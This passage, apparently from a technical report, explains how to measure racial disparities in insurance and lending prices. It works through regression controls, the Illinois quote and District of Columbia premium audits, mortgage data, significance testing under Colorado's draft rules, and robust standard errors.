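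A simulation supports this explanation. In the simulated population, race had no direct effect on frisks, but officers responded to poor predictors of risk. At equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for White pedestrians. The kitchen-sink regression showed almost no difference, while the risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true figures.

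An officer may also know things that the records omit. The researchers therefore assumed a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Even under this assumption, Black and Hispanic pedestrians were more likely to be frisked than White pedestrians at the same risk. Jung and colleagues later let the analyst choose an average error for the risk estimates, then find the largest and smallest disparities consistent with that error.

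The method can also account for reasons other than risk. The researchers added location as a control because police might have had grounds for a different policy in some neighborhoods. The odds ratio then fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people and stayed at 2.0 for Black people. The researchers warn that adding such controls can bring back included-variable bias.

### Estimating risk from insurance claims

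An insurer would measure risk by expected claims. It observes claims only from people it covers, just as the police learned about weapons only from people they frisked. Suppose underwriters turn down some applicants who seem unhealthy in a phone interview that nobody records. The approved applicants are then healthier than their files suggest, so a model based on their claims will underestimate the risk of the denied applicants. If Black applicants are denied for this reason more often, the regression will overstate the approval gap.

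Life insurers also have few deaths to learn from, and many have used external data for only a short time. If 2 in 1,000 customers die each year, an insurer with 10,000 policies has about 20 claims a year, which is too few to show whether credit history improves a forecast that already includes medical history.

Errors in the risk measure can bring back part of the omitted-variable bias. Suppose the credit penalty predicts nothing and the analyst has only a noisy copy of the risk index. Random error doubles the index's variance within each group from 100 to 200, so the price rises by an average of $1.80 per point of the noisy index instead of $3.60. The regression then removes only $18 of the $60 gap between the groups and leaves $42, although the gap between customers with the same true risk is $24.

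A single estimate of the gap may also average over opposite effects at different levels of risk. In the New York data, officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians when the risk was low, but less often when it was high. An insurer could likewise charge low-risk Black customers $20 too much and high-risk Black customers $20 too little, and the regression might show no gap. The analyst can check for this by estimating the gap separately at several levels of risk.

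### When the claims data are biased

Controlling for expected claims works only if past claims are a fair measure of cost. A talk abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel's two talks at Columbia next week)* warns that analysts must carefully define and measure the target of prediction to avoid entrenching biases in the data. Optum's algorithm failed this way when it used past medical spending to measure patients' needs.

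Suppose Black and White drivers with the same auto insurer both cause accidents costing an average of $600 a year per driver. But when a collision has no clear cause, adjusters blame Black drivers more often, which raises those drivers' average recorded claims to $660. If the insurer charges Black drivers $60 more, a regression that controls for expected claims shows no racial gap in price, because the extra charge matches the bias in the recorded claims.

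Bias in the opposite direction can create a gap. If the insurer wrongly rejects some valid claims from Black customers, it pays out less on their policies, and a regression will show that their premiums are too high relative to their recorded claims. The finding is useful because those customers do get less for their money, but the fault lies in how the insurer handles claims, and cutting their premiums would leave the rejected claimants unpaid.

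An analyst can compare recorded claims with a measure that the insurer's staff influence less, such as police reports or photographs of the damage, although those may also be biased. Colorado's act also covers claims decisions, so regulators can test them separately.

This problem affects life insurance less because adjusters have little influence over whether a death appears in the records. Death rates may still reflect unequal access to health care, but those deaths are real losses to the insurer. Under Colorado's definition, they can support a higher price even if the inequality behind them is unjust.

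### How gaps changed in US mortgage data

Mortgage data let researchers test on a large scale how controls affect measured disparities, because lenders record applicants' race and, since 2018, several measures of credit quality. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) used nearly all US mortgage applications reported for 2018 and 2019 to measure gaps in denials and interest rates relative to non-Hispanic White applicants. Both were economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator.

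One study ran five regressions. The first had no controls. The second added credit score, the ratio of debt payments to income, and the ratio of the loan to the home's value, each with a linear effect. The third sorted these measures into narrow bands, such as 10-point ranges of credit score, and the fourth allowed every combination of bands to have its own effect. The fifth kept these controls and compared applicants only with others at the same lender.

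The results for about 4.1 million applications for standard 30-year home purchase loans, and 3.8 million loans made, were:

| | No controls | Straight lines | Bands | Combinations of bands | Same lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Denial gap (percentage points)** | | | | | |
| Black | 8.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Hispanic | 4.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Asian | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
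| **Interest rate gap (hundredths of a percentage point)** | | | | | |
| Black | 17.8 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Hispanic | 21.2 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| Asian | −12.9 | −11.9 | −10.4 | −10.3 | −8.3 |

For Black applicants, the three credit measures account for more than half of the denial gap and nearly all of the interest rate gap. The remaining denial gap is large relative to the White denial rate of 5.3%. Black applicants were about 50% more likely to be denied than White applicants at the same lender with the same combination of credit measures.

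The form of a control mattered almost as much as its presence. Replacing straight lines with bands cut the Black interest rate gap from 4.3 to 0.2 and raised the Hispanic denial gap from 1.4 points to 2.0. A straight line gives every point of credit score the same effect, so it fits badly around the cutoffs that lenders often use. For example, the two largest buyers of mortgages required a credit score of at least 620, and denials jumped when debt payments exceeded half of income. An insurer that groups ages or health scores into classes creates the same problem.

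Comparing applicants at the same lender reduced the Hispanic interest rate gap from 9.6 to 2.0, so most of the gap that credit measures could not explain came from differences between lenders. A regulator examining one lender would want to exclude those differences, but in a study of the whole market, controlling for the lender could hide a real disadvantage. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev note that differences between lenders may restrict a group's access to credit even if each lender treats its own applicants fairly.

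Adding controls sometimes widened the gap. In a wider sample of 11 million applications that also included refinancing and government-backed loans, the Black denial gap fell from 10.2 points to 3.9 with bands, then rose to 4.3 with combinations of bands. Among the loans made in that sample, the Black interest rate gap fell from 18.4 to 0.3 with straight-line controls, then rose to 3.1 with the lender control.

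The two economists deliberately left out geography. Some lenders set rates by location and others charge the same rates nationwide, but the data do not show which lenders do which. Suppose Hispanic borrowers in one city mostly use an expensive lender with a single national rate. Controlling for the city would attribute that lender's high rates to location and understate the Hispanic gap. This is also a reason not to control for ZIP code when testing an insurer that does not use it to set prices.

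The researchers also lacked some information that lenders use, such as cash reserves. Income is a poor substitute, since wealth differs by race even among people with equal incomes. So they calculated how strong a missing factor would have to be to erase each gap in the third regression. A factor as closely related to race and denials as credit score could not erase the Black denial gap, but one twice as strong could. The Black interest rate gap was so small that a much weaker factor would erase it. The Hispanic interest rate gap, at 9.9, would remain after controlling for a factor as strong as credit score, but not for one twice as strong.

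Lewis-Faupel and Tenev suggest that their adjusted gaps indicate an upper limit on the market-wide effect of discrimination. That reading is plausible for disparate treatment, where lenders differ in how they treat applicants with the same credit measures. It does not extend to disparate impact, because the data do not record whether borrowers repaid. The fall in the gap from 8.4 points to 3.2 corrects for omitted-variable bias if credit scores measure risk accurately, but part of it is included-variable bias if the scores overstate the risk of lending to Black applicants.

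## What audits of insurance prices have found

The most detailed public audits of insurers' prices concern auto insurance. An audit in Illinois compared what one hypothetical driver would pay in different neighborhoods and found higher prices in minority areas. An audit by the District of Columbia's insurance department compared what actual customers paid and found that Black customers paid more. Control variables reduced both gaps but did not eliminate them. But the District's audit also included claims, and Black customers' claims were higher by a larger margin than their premiums.

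### Illinois quotes by ZIP code

In 2017, Larson, Angwin, Kirchner and Mattu of the news organization ProPublica published a set of auto insurance quotes for Illinois, which Huang and Hooker reanalyzed in 2026. The quotes are the annual liability premiums from 34 insurers in 923 ZIP codes for the same schoolteacher with a clean record. Race is measured by the makeup of each ZIP code, which counts as majority-minority if at least half of its residents are not White. Of the 923 ZIP codes, 104 meet that definition.

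The average quote was $482 in majority-minority ZIP codes and $356 elsewhere, a raw gap of $126. Huang and Hooker's log-linear regressions, one for each company, control for location in Chicago and for the area's average cost of claims per insured car, a figure from the state's insurance department. Every company still quoted more in majority-minority ZIP codes. These are eight of the 34 results:

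| Company | Adjusted gap | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property and Casualty | 42.7% | $158 |
| Allstate Indemnity | 37.4% | $138 |
| State Farm Mutual | 24.8% | $92 |
| Allstate Fire and Casualty | 24.0% | $89 |
| Geico General | 17.9% | $66 |
| Progressive Direct | 17.0% | $63 |
| USAA Casualty | 9.5% | $35 |
| Garrison Property and Casualty | 9.1% | $34 |

The 34 gaps average $84, so the two controls removed about a third of the raw gap. The dollar figures use the average premium for all companies, so the actual gap is larger at companies that charge more than average and smaller at those that charge less.

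Several of the companies belong to the same corporate groups, so the audit covers fewer than 34 independent pricing systems. For example, State Farm's two companies have identical gaps, as do Geico General and Government Employees Insurance. The gaps at Allstate's two companies differ by $49, so the gap a driver faces can depend on which company in a group provides the quote.

The regressions also weight every ZIP code equally, regardless of population, and the $84 average weights every company equally, regardless of how many cars it insures. The $84 figure therefore describes the companies' price lists and does not estimate how much more the average driver in a minority area pays.

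### The dispute over claims costs

The insurance industry objected in 2017 that the state's figure for average claims is an imperfect substitute for the risk each insurer calculates. The accuracy of the adjusted gap depends on how well that figure controls for risk.

On the state's figures, claims explain little of the difference in price. Premiums were 35.5% higher in majority-minority ZIP codes than elsewhere, while claims were 11.6% higher before rounding, averaging $179 per car compared with $161. Subtracting claims from premiums leaves $303 in majority-minority ZIP codes and $195 elsewhere, so $108 of the $126 gap in premiums remains.

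But the state's figure is an average for everyone who insures a car in the area, while the quotes are for one careful 30-year-old teacher. Suppose claims in one ZIP code cost $20 more per car than in another because more teenagers live there. The teacher is no riskier in that ZIP code, yet the regression would treat a $20 surcharge on the teacher as justified. Or suppose heavy traffic adds $60 to the teacher's expected claims, but many of the neighbors rarely drive, so the area's average rises by only $20. The regression would count the other $40 of real cost as part of the racial gap.

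The claims data are from 2012 to 2014 and the quotes are from 2017, so insurers may have had newer figures that supported larger price differences. Each insurer's customers can also have different claims from the average for the area. When a control variable contains random errors like these, controlling for it usually removes too little of a gap.

The objection makes the adjusted gaps uncertain, but they might remain even if it were addressed. An insurer could check by repeating the regression with its own claims for each ZIP code, which the public data do not include. Huang and Hooker present their results as an illustration of their method, not as a judgment of any company or evidence of intent.

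After a similar finding in California, Consumer Reports asked the state's insurance commissioner to investigate price differences that average risk could not explain (Laitin, 2019, *Testimony of Anna Laitin*). The resulting review linked the differences to insurers' incorrect application of a provision in California law, a cause that a regression on quotes could not have identified.

### From ZIP codes to people

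Insurers quote the same price to everyone with the same profile in a ZIP code, so White residents of majority-minority areas get the higher price too. An $84 gap between ZIP codes therefore does not mean that minority drivers pay $84 more than White drivers.

Suppose two ZIP codes each have 1,000 drivers, all of them Black or White. In the first, 70% of drivers are Black and everyone pays $480. In the second, 10% are Black and everyone pays $360. Of the 800 Black drivers, 700 pay the higher price, for an average of $465. Of the 1,200 White drivers, 300 pay it, for an average of $390. The average gap between Black and White drivers is $75, which is smaller than the $120 gap between the ZIP codes.

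The gap between real customers could also be larger than the gap between ZIP codes, because the quotes leave out any effect of credit history or past accidents. The North Carolina study assigned local premiums to individual voters, which solves the first problem, but it also used one standardized driver. Measuring the full gap requires data on the premiums real customers pay.

### What drivers in the District of Columbia paid

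DISB, the District's insurance department, collected those premiums from 23 insurers. Its main analysis covers policies with one car and one driver, which make up 64% of the District's auto policies and 54% of premiums. O'Neil's consultancy, ORCAA, used BIFSG to label each customer with their most likely group.

White customers paid an average of $705 a year, Asian and Pacific Islander customers $722, Hispanic customers $849 and Black customers $1,031. The raw gap between Black and White customers was $326, or 46%. Quotes followed the same pattern, so the gap does not seem to come from differences in who decided to buy. DISB also found that agents' quotes were lower than those from other sales channels and had a smaller racial gap, but that Black consumers were less likely to get quotes from agents.

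Controlling for four factors, including age and driving record, reduced the premium gap from $325 to $295. The full set of controls, which added marital status, coverage limits and whether the driver had let earlier insurance lapse, reduced it to $271. Using the logarithm of the premium gave substantially the same results.

Location cannot explain much of this gap directly, because the District does not let auto insurers set prices by territory. DISB suspects other factors for which it lacked usable data, including credit scores and discounts for owning a home, having more education, buying several kinds of insurance or paying the whole premium at once. The last discount favors people with savings. At average prices, a Black customer would have to pay $1,031 up front to get it, compared with $705 for a White customer.

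Insurers calculate premiums from fixed rating plans that do not include race. The remaining $271 must therefore come from rating factors that the regression omits or treats too crudely, or from Black and White customers using insurers with different prices. DISB's actuaries had already approved those plans as not unfairly discriminatory, so DISB instead asks whether average premiums are close enough after accounting for factors it considers acceptable. It has not set a threshold for "close enough". In their written answers, none of the insurers reported checking whether a factor was correlated with race before using it.

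In a 2024 letter to DISB on the draft report, the American Academy of Actuaries listed other missing controls, such as deductibles, annual mileage and type of car. It also objected that the study put drivers with one minor violation in the same category as drivers with three at-fault accidents, although insurers usually add a surcharge for each incident. If Black drivers have more incidents within a category, the regression counts the extra surcharges as part of the racial gap. DISB found that the gap increased with the severity of the driving record, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

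Other choices could make the $271 figure understate the disparity. DISB controls for marital status, even though it names marital status as a possible proxy for race. It also controls for lapses in coverage, which may happen because a driver could not afford an earlier premium.

The study combines all the insurers without controlling for the company, so it could show a racial gap even if no insurer had one. For example, if one insurer charges everyone $700, another charges everyone $1,100, and 75% of White drivers but only 25% of Black drivers use the cheaper one, White drivers pay $800 on average and Black drivers pay $1,000. The mortgage study found that differences between lenders explained much of one interest rate gap, and differences between insurers may have a similar effect here. The public cannot check this because the department committed on its project page, *Initiative to Evaluate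 Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, not to release data on individual companies.

Errors in inferred race could make the measured gap too large or too small. The ban on pricing by territory removes one way these errors can exaggerate the gap. But if credit scores differ between neighborhoods even among people of the same race, as they may, address would still be related to both inferred race and price.

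### Comparing premiums with claims

DISB was able to match premiums to claims for 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020. The averages per policy were:

| Inferred race | Premium | Claims paid | Claims divided by premiums | Premium minus claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | $709.96 | $256.49 | 36% | $453.47 |
| API | $734.54 | $279.76 | 38% | $454.78 |
| Hispanic | $858.82 | $370.32 | 43% | $488.50 |
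| Black | $1,024.42 | $611.54 | 60% | $412.88 |

Black customers paid $314 more than White customers, but their claims cost $355 more. This left insurers about $41 less per Black customer to cover expenses and profit. On these figures, insurers did not overcharge Black customers as a group relative to the cost of their claims. Fixed expenses alone would not explain the $41 difference, because adding the same amount to every customer's expected claims would leave insurers the same number of dollars per customer in each group.

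The result for Hispanic customers depends on the measure. Claims took up a larger share of their premiums than of White customers' premiums, which suggests that they got more for their money. But after paying claims, insurers had $35 more left per policy from Hispanic customers than from White customers. Hispanic customers therefore paid $35 too much if expenses are the same for every policy, but too little if expenses rise in proportion to premiums.

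When DISB released the final report in November 2024, NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurance companies, emphasized the legal standard. It called the study's methodology flawed and argued that the study still did not support the idea that insurers discriminate unfairly against protected groups. The claims data support that argument for Black customers as a group, but insurers could still be overcharging some Black customers, such as those with low expected claims, and undercharging others.

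The American Academy of Actuaries warned against drawing conclusions about any group's profitability unless the premiums and claims are well aligned. About 85% of drivers had no claims, so a few expensive accidents can affect a group's average.

DISB argues that higher claims do not show that Black or Hispanic drivers drive less safely. Wealthier drivers can pay for minor damage themselves instead of filing a claim, and they are more likely to have off-street parking and better roads. Police may also enforce traffic laws unevenly, which would affect driving records. The study has no direct measure of driving, so it cannot separate these causes. The causes matter more for policy than under the cost standard, because a claim costs the insurer the same whatever caused it. DISB suggests considering road improvements, subsidies and tax credits as well as changes to insurance pricing.

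The department also tested whether earlier claims explained the gap. It regressed each driver's new premium on the old premium, the number of claims during the old policy and race, using 84,565 pairs of consecutive policy periods. Each claim raised the next premium by about $30. Since most drivers have no claims, DISB concluded that claims could explain little of the $271 gap. But the old premium already reflects earlier accidents, so the $30 measures only the latest surcharge.

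In the same regression, Black drivers' new premiums were $35 higher with the old premium and claims held constant. The report calls this a "hike", which is probably wrong, because a racial gap in premiums that did not grow could also produce a coefficient close to $35. On average, only about 91 cents of each dollar of difference in the old premium carries over to the new one. If the gap was $326 in both periods, about $295 of it would carry over, and the coefficient on race would pick up most of the remaining $31.

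### The District's next steps

The dispute over what to do next centers on credit scores. At a congressional hearing in November 2023, a representative of another trade group, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, cited studies linking credit scores to hard braking and acceleration. DISB replied in its report that it would accept hard braking itself as an explanation for higher premiums, but that an insurer using a substitute for it, such as a credit score, should have to show that the substitute's benefit for predicting claims outweighs its role as a proxy for race.

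The department proposed such a balancing test in January 2026. Legal Aid DC (2026), a legal services organization, describes it as the last of three "sieves" for rating factors. The first allows factors with a rational explanation, such as driving record, and the second exempts certain factors that insurers have used historically. The balancing test scores a factor by dividing how much it adds to the prediction of risk by how much of the racial gap it would explain. A factor that predicts claims well and barely changes the gap gets a high score.

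*Draft Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2026), from the insurers' group NAMIC, asks DISB to withdraw the test or revise it substantially. It objects that the proposal does not fully define either part of the ratio or set a passing score, and that a factor's score can depend on the order in which the analyst adds factors. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Automobile Insurance Balancing Test* (2026) adds that the two parts of the ratio are not comparable, and recommends weighing them by judgment instead. It also recommends that DISB run the tests itself on industry-wide data, because small insurers may have too little data for reliable results.

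The actuaries and Legal Aid DC both argue that long use by insurers should not exempt a factor. Legal Aid DC points out that redlining also had a long history and generated plenty of data. It wants insurers to prove that each factor has a substantial link to losses and that no less discriminatory alternative would predict losses about as well. It also wants the District to ban some factors, including credit information, education and homeownership.

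DISB has also drafted a second data call, for claims from 2022 to 2024 at the ten largest auto insurers. DISB would use it to look for racial differences in the size and handling of claims and to compare claims with road conditions. But the draft did not expressly request premiums or the main rating variables, including credit scores, according to NAMIC's *Draft Private Passenger Auto Claims and Policy Data Call* (2026). This omission is serious because DISB had named credit scores as a possible cause of the gap. Without them, the new data could help DISB explain why claims differ, but not determine how much of the $271 comes from credit scores.

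### How much of each gap the controls removed

Subtracting claims removes little of the gap in the Illinois audit but all of it in the District's. This may be partly because the Illinois audit compares one low-risk driver's quotes with the average claims of everyone in the area, while the District's study compares customers' premiums with their own claims.

| Audit and comparison | Raw gap | What the analysis accounts for | Remaining gap | Share removed |
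|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, majority-minority and other ZIP codes | $126 | Area claims, subtracted from premiums | $108 | 14% |
| Illinois, same comparison | $126 | Area claims and Chicago, in regressions | $84 on average | 33% |
| District of Columbia, Black and White customers | $325 | Four factors, including age and driving record | $295 | 9% |
| District of Columbia, same comparison | $325 | Full set of controls | $271 | 17% |
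| District of Columbia, policies with matched claims | $314 | Customers' own claims, subtracted from premiums | −$41 | 113% |

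## When a gap is statistically significant

The District's audit covered more than 200,000 policies, so chance alone could hardly produce a gap of hundreds of dollars. A small life insurer may have only a hundred Black applicants a year. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's draft, an insurer checks the size of a gap only if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value depends on the number of applicants as well as the size of the gap, so a large insurer may have to continue the test when a small insurer with the same gap does not.

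### How sample size changes the result

The distance of an estimated gap from zero, measured in standard errors, is called *z*. In a two-sided test, a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction gives a p-value below 0.05. For a logistic regression with race as the only variable, the standard error depends on four counts. Suppose an insurer approves 1,800 of 2,000 White applicants (90%) and 84 of 100 Black applicants (84%):

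**standard error = √(1/1,800 + 1/200 + 1/84 + 1/16) = 0.28**

The numbers under the root are the counts of approved and denied White applicants, then approved and denied Black applicants. The coefficient is −0.54, so *z* is −1.9. The smallest count, the 16 denied Black applicants, accounts for 78% of the squared standard error, so adding thousands of White applicants would barely reduce it.

| White applicants | Black applicants | Approval rates | Gap | Size of *z* | p-value |
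|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 90% and 89% | 1 point | 7.3 | Under one in a trillion |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 90% and 84% | 6 points | 6.0 | Under one in a million |
| 2,000 | 100 | 90% and 84% | 6 points | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 90% and 83% | 7 points | 2.2 | 0.027 |

The insurer with a 6-point gap and 100 Black applicants can stop at Colorado's first step, even though its gap exceeds the 5-point threshold. The insurer with a 1-point gap has a tiny p-value but can stop at the second step because its gap is below that threshold.

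The result in the last row also depends on which p-value the insurer uses. Statistical software can report one for the logistic coefficient and another for the marginal effect. With no control variables, the test of the marginal effect is the same as a simple test of the difference between two percentages, which gives a *z* of 1.8 and a p-value of 0.067. The draft refers to a significant "difference in approval rates" for each race variable in the logistic regression. The more natural reading is that this refers to the coefficient, in which case the insurer would have to continue testing. If it used the marginal effect instead, it could stop despite a 7-point gap.

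### The smallest gap an insurer can detect

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that an insurer treats groups equally. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is the range of true values reasonably consistent with the data. In the example with 16 denials, it runs from about 1 point in favor of Black applicants to 13 points against them. In equivalence testing, analysts use this range to check whether the data can rule out a large gap.

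The power of a test is its chance of producing a significant result when a gap of a given size really exists. If the White approval rate stays at 90%, the small insurer's result becomes significant once it denies 17 of its 100 Black applicants. The number of denials varies by luck, so the power depends on the true rate:

| True Black approval rate | True gap | Chance of at least 17 denials |
|---|---|---|
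| 85% | 5 points | 33% |
| 84% | 6 points | 43% |
| 80% | 10 points | 81% |

Analysts usually aim for 80% power. At that level, the smallest gap this insurer could detect is about 10 points, twice Colorado's threshold. To detect a 5-point gap with the same power, it would need a little over 300 Black applicants and 6,000 White ones.

The smallest gap a test can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for a real gap to pass that threshold four times out of five. Suppose premiums per $1,000 of cover average $1.20, with a standard deviation of 60 cents. With 2,000 White and 100 Black policyholders, the standard error of the gap is about 6 cents, so the smallest detectable gap is about 17 cents, or 14% of the average premium.

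Huang and Hooker suggest planning an audit from a small pilot. Adapted to a two-sided test with 80% power, their rule is:

**sample needed = pilot sample × (2.8 × pilot standard error ÷ gap to detect)²**

If 500 quotes give a standard error of $10, detecting a $15 gap takes about 1,740 quotes. Halving the gap would quadruple the number.

Insurers can test only the applicants they have, whereas auditors can enlarge their samples by requesting more quotes. The American Academy of Actuaries warned in 2023 that small companies and fraternal insurers, which are member-based societies, may have too few applications or policies from each racial group. Testing within policy types, as the Academy suggests, would make the samples even smaller. Splitting 100 Black applicants among four products leaves about 25 in each, too few to detect anything but an extreme disparity.

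### Pooling several years

Colorado's draft partly addresses the shortage by adding each year's applications to the earlier ones. If the small insurer had the same applicant numbers and approval rates in a second year, its *z* would rise from 1.9 to 2.7 and its p-value would fall to 0.007. After four such years, the standard error would be half its first-year value.

However, old decisions stay in the pool. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of applicants each year and no gap for three years, then adopts a model with a 12-point gap. The pooled gap at the end of the fourth year is 3 points, so the new model passes. If instead the insurer had an 8-point gap for three years and then eliminated it, the pooled gap would still be 6 points a year later.

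Pooling years can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single year. Suppose an insurer approves 95% of applicants of each race in one year and 85% in the next. It has 1,000 White applicants each year, but the number of Black applicants rises from 50 to 150. The pooled approval rates are 90% for White applicants and 87.5% for Black applicants. A control for year would remove the gap, but the draft's five permitted controls do not include year or model version.

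A regulator could require separate results for each model version alongside the pooled result. The separate results would be less precise, but they would show whether the current model differs from the old ones.

### Several tests at once

At a threshold of 0.05, an insurer with no true gap has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test. The draft compares three groups with White customers on two outcomes, which makes six tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Running all six on each of five models would raise it to 79%. The actual chances are usually lower, because the tests share the same White customers and often the same applicants.

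Repeating the test every year also raises the chance of a false alarm. Five tests on five separate years of data would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is about 14% if each year's test uses all the data collected so far, because the tests then share data.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, a p-value must be below 0.0083 to count as significant. The stricter threshold also makes real gaps harder to detect. The small insurer would need 19 denials instead of 17 for a significant result, and the chance of detecting a true 10-point gap would fall from 81% to 64%. The draft contains no correction and no minimum sample size.

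For a large insurer, the magnitude threshold already prevents most false alarms. With 100,000 applicants in each group, chance would practically never produce a 5-point gap. The threshold doesn't prevent false alarms for an insurer with fewer than about 150 Black and 3,000 White applicants and a White approval rate of 90%, because any shortfall in Black approvals large enough to be significant is also larger than 5 points. A correction for multiple tests would help most at these small companies, but it would also reduce the power of their tests, which have the least power to begin with.

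Huang and Hooker recommend correcting for multiple tests when an auditor checks several suspected proxy variables within one company, but not across companies, because each verdict concerns only one firm. That makes sense for enforcement, but a regulator who tests 34 insurers should expect one or two false alarms even if none of them has a gap.

### Extra uncertainty from inferred race

Using inferred race reduces a test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real gap. *Power of Tests for a Dichotomous Independent Variable Measured with Error* (2008) used 271,479 Medicare survey responses to compare ways of testing for a difference between two groups when group membership is only predicted. When each person is given a single predicted label, the test's efficiency is roughly the square of the share of correct labels. If 80% of labels are correct, efficiency is about 64%, so an insurer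 would need around 1.6 times as many customers to match a test with known race. Entering each person's predicted probability of group membership in the regression usually gives more power than using labels.

The race probabilities are also estimates, because they come from census data that contain errors. An ordinary standard error is calculated as if an 80% chance of being Black were exact. Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates*, measured this extra uncertainty with a "dual bootstrap". A bootstrap measures how much the gap varies across new samples drawn repeatedly from the data. The usual version redraws only the customers, while the dual version also redraws the data behind the race probabilities.

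The usual and dual bootstraps gave very different results when a model learned to predict race from just 100 people. With 5,000 customers, 95% intervals contained the true gap only 54% of the time under the usual bootstrap, compared with 94% under the dual one. But BISG uses census data on millions of people. In a national simulation with BISG, the two methods gave the same standard errors, to two decimal places, for White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander people. The standard errors differed for multiracial people and for American Indians and Alaska Natives, two small groups that Colorado's draft leaves out.

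Lu and colleagues conclude that bias is probably a larger source of error in BISG than random variation. A larger sample does not reduce that bias. Xin and colleagues divide the error in a regression on inferred race into sampling noise, which shrinks as the sample grows, and error from mixing groups, which does not. In the earlier example, where wrong labels shrank a 7-point gap to 4.5 points, a sample of a million applicants would give a very precise estimate, but it would still be 4.5 points instead of 7.

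### When the price formula leaves nothing to chance

The usual standard error for a linear regression treats the residuals as random noise. This is reasonable for an outcome like blood pressure, which varies even among patients of the same age and weight. Huang and Hooker argue that it is not reasonable for deterministic prices, where the residuals exist only because the audit regression is simpler than the insurer's formula.

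The invented auto insurer charges drivers aged 25 and over $120 a month, plus a $10 surcharge in some ZIP codes. Suppose an auditor regresses these drivers' premiums on race alone. The surcharge applies to 10% of White drivers and 60% of Black drivers, so their average premiums are $121 and $126, a gap of $5. Residuals are −$1 or +$9 for White drivers and −$6 or +$4 for Black drivers, depending only on whether the driver pays the surcharge, which the regression omits.

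The classical formula for the variance of the coefficients is:

**classical variance = s² (X′X)⁻¹**

*X* is a table with one row for each customer and one column for each variable in the regression, including a column of ones for the constant. *X′* is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and *s*² is roughly the average squared residual. The result is a grid of numbers, and the square root of the diagonal entry for race is the standard error of the gap.

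Using a single *s*² for everyone assumes that the typical size of the residuals does not depend on race or the controls. In the example it does depend on race, since the average squared residual is 9 for White drivers and 24 for Black drivers. Robust formulas avoid this assumption by using each customer's own squared residual. The version that Huang and Hooker recommend, called HC3, is:

**HC3 variance = (X′X)⁻¹ [ Σ xᵢxᵢ′ rᵢ² / (1 − hᵢ)² ] (X′X)⁻¹**

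Here *xᵢ* is the column of customer *i*'s values, *rᵢ* is their residual, and Σ sums over all customers. The leverage *hᵢ* = *xᵢ*′(*X′X*)⁻¹*xᵢ* measures how unusual the customer's values are. Unusual customers pull the fitted line toward themselves, which makes their residuals misleadingly small, and dividing by (1 − *hᵢ*)² compensates. Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator because the part in brackets sits between two identical terms.

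In the example, the classical formula can err in either direction:

| Drivers in the sample | Classical standard error | HC3 standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 White and 100 Black | $0.32 | $0.50 |
| 100 White and 2,000 Black | $0.49 | $0.32 |

In the first row, the classical formula gives too little weight to the large variation among the few Black drivers, so it makes the gap look more certain than it is. In the second row, it makes the gap look less certain than it is. The $5 gap is at least 10 standard errors from zero in every case, so it is statistically significant whichever formula is used.

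The Illinois price gaps gave a similar result when Huang and Hooker calculated both standard errors for all 34 companies. The HC3 standard error was 1.775 times the classical one at Economy Preferred, the highest ratio, and 0.685 times at Trumbull, the lowest. The two differed by more than 15% at 14 companies. The paper describes a shift of up to "a factor of 2.6", which is the highest ratio divided by the lowest, but the largest change at any one insurer was an increase of 78%. All 34 gaps were significant with either standard error, and each was more than seven HC3 standard errors from zero.

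Using robust standard errors could change whether a gap near the threshold counts as statistically significant. A gap 2.5 classical standard errors from zero has a p-value of about 0.01. If the robust standard error were 1.775 times as large, the p-value would be about 0.16. Colorado's draft requires a p-value but does not specify which standard error formula to use, so an insurer near the threshold could choose the one that lets it stop testing.

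For approval rates with no control variables, the problem disappears in large samples. The average of a yes-or-no outcome determines its spread, so the usual logistic formula already allows for a different spread in each group. If the regression includes controls that do not match how the insurer decides, the two formulas can again give different results.

### How much of the correction is new

Most of this remedy is standard practice. The economist Halbert White published the basic sandwich formula in 1980, and analysts routinely use it when random variation is larger for some people than for others. Huang and Hooker acknowledge this but argue that a deterministic price requires it for a different reason, which is that the price has no random variation.

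Buja, Berk and colleagues had already shown in *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014) that the sandwich formula remains valid in large samples when the outcome follows exactly from the inputs but the regression has the wrong shape. Suppose a price is always the square of a risk score. Customers with scores of 0 and 1 pay $0 and $1, so a line through those points has a slope of 1. Customers with scores of 1 and 2 pay $1 and $4, which gives a slope of 3. The estimate depends on which customers are in the sample, even though the price involves no chance. A follow-up, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends the argument to other types of regression.

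Classical and robust standard errors can differ as much in ordinary social data as they do in the Illinois prices. In a regression analysis of homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues found robust standard errors from 0.58 to 1.84 times the classical ones. The coefficient on industrial land use was 2.8 classical standard errors from zero but only 1.5 robust ones, so it was significant only with the classical standard error.

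An auditor who already uses robust standard errors therefore needs to change little when estimating a gap. Huang and Hooker's warning matters for those who rely on the default output of statistical software. Their more original contribution concerns the variance of the change in a coefficient when race is added to the regression. The variable test requires this variance.

### What a p-value means for an entire book

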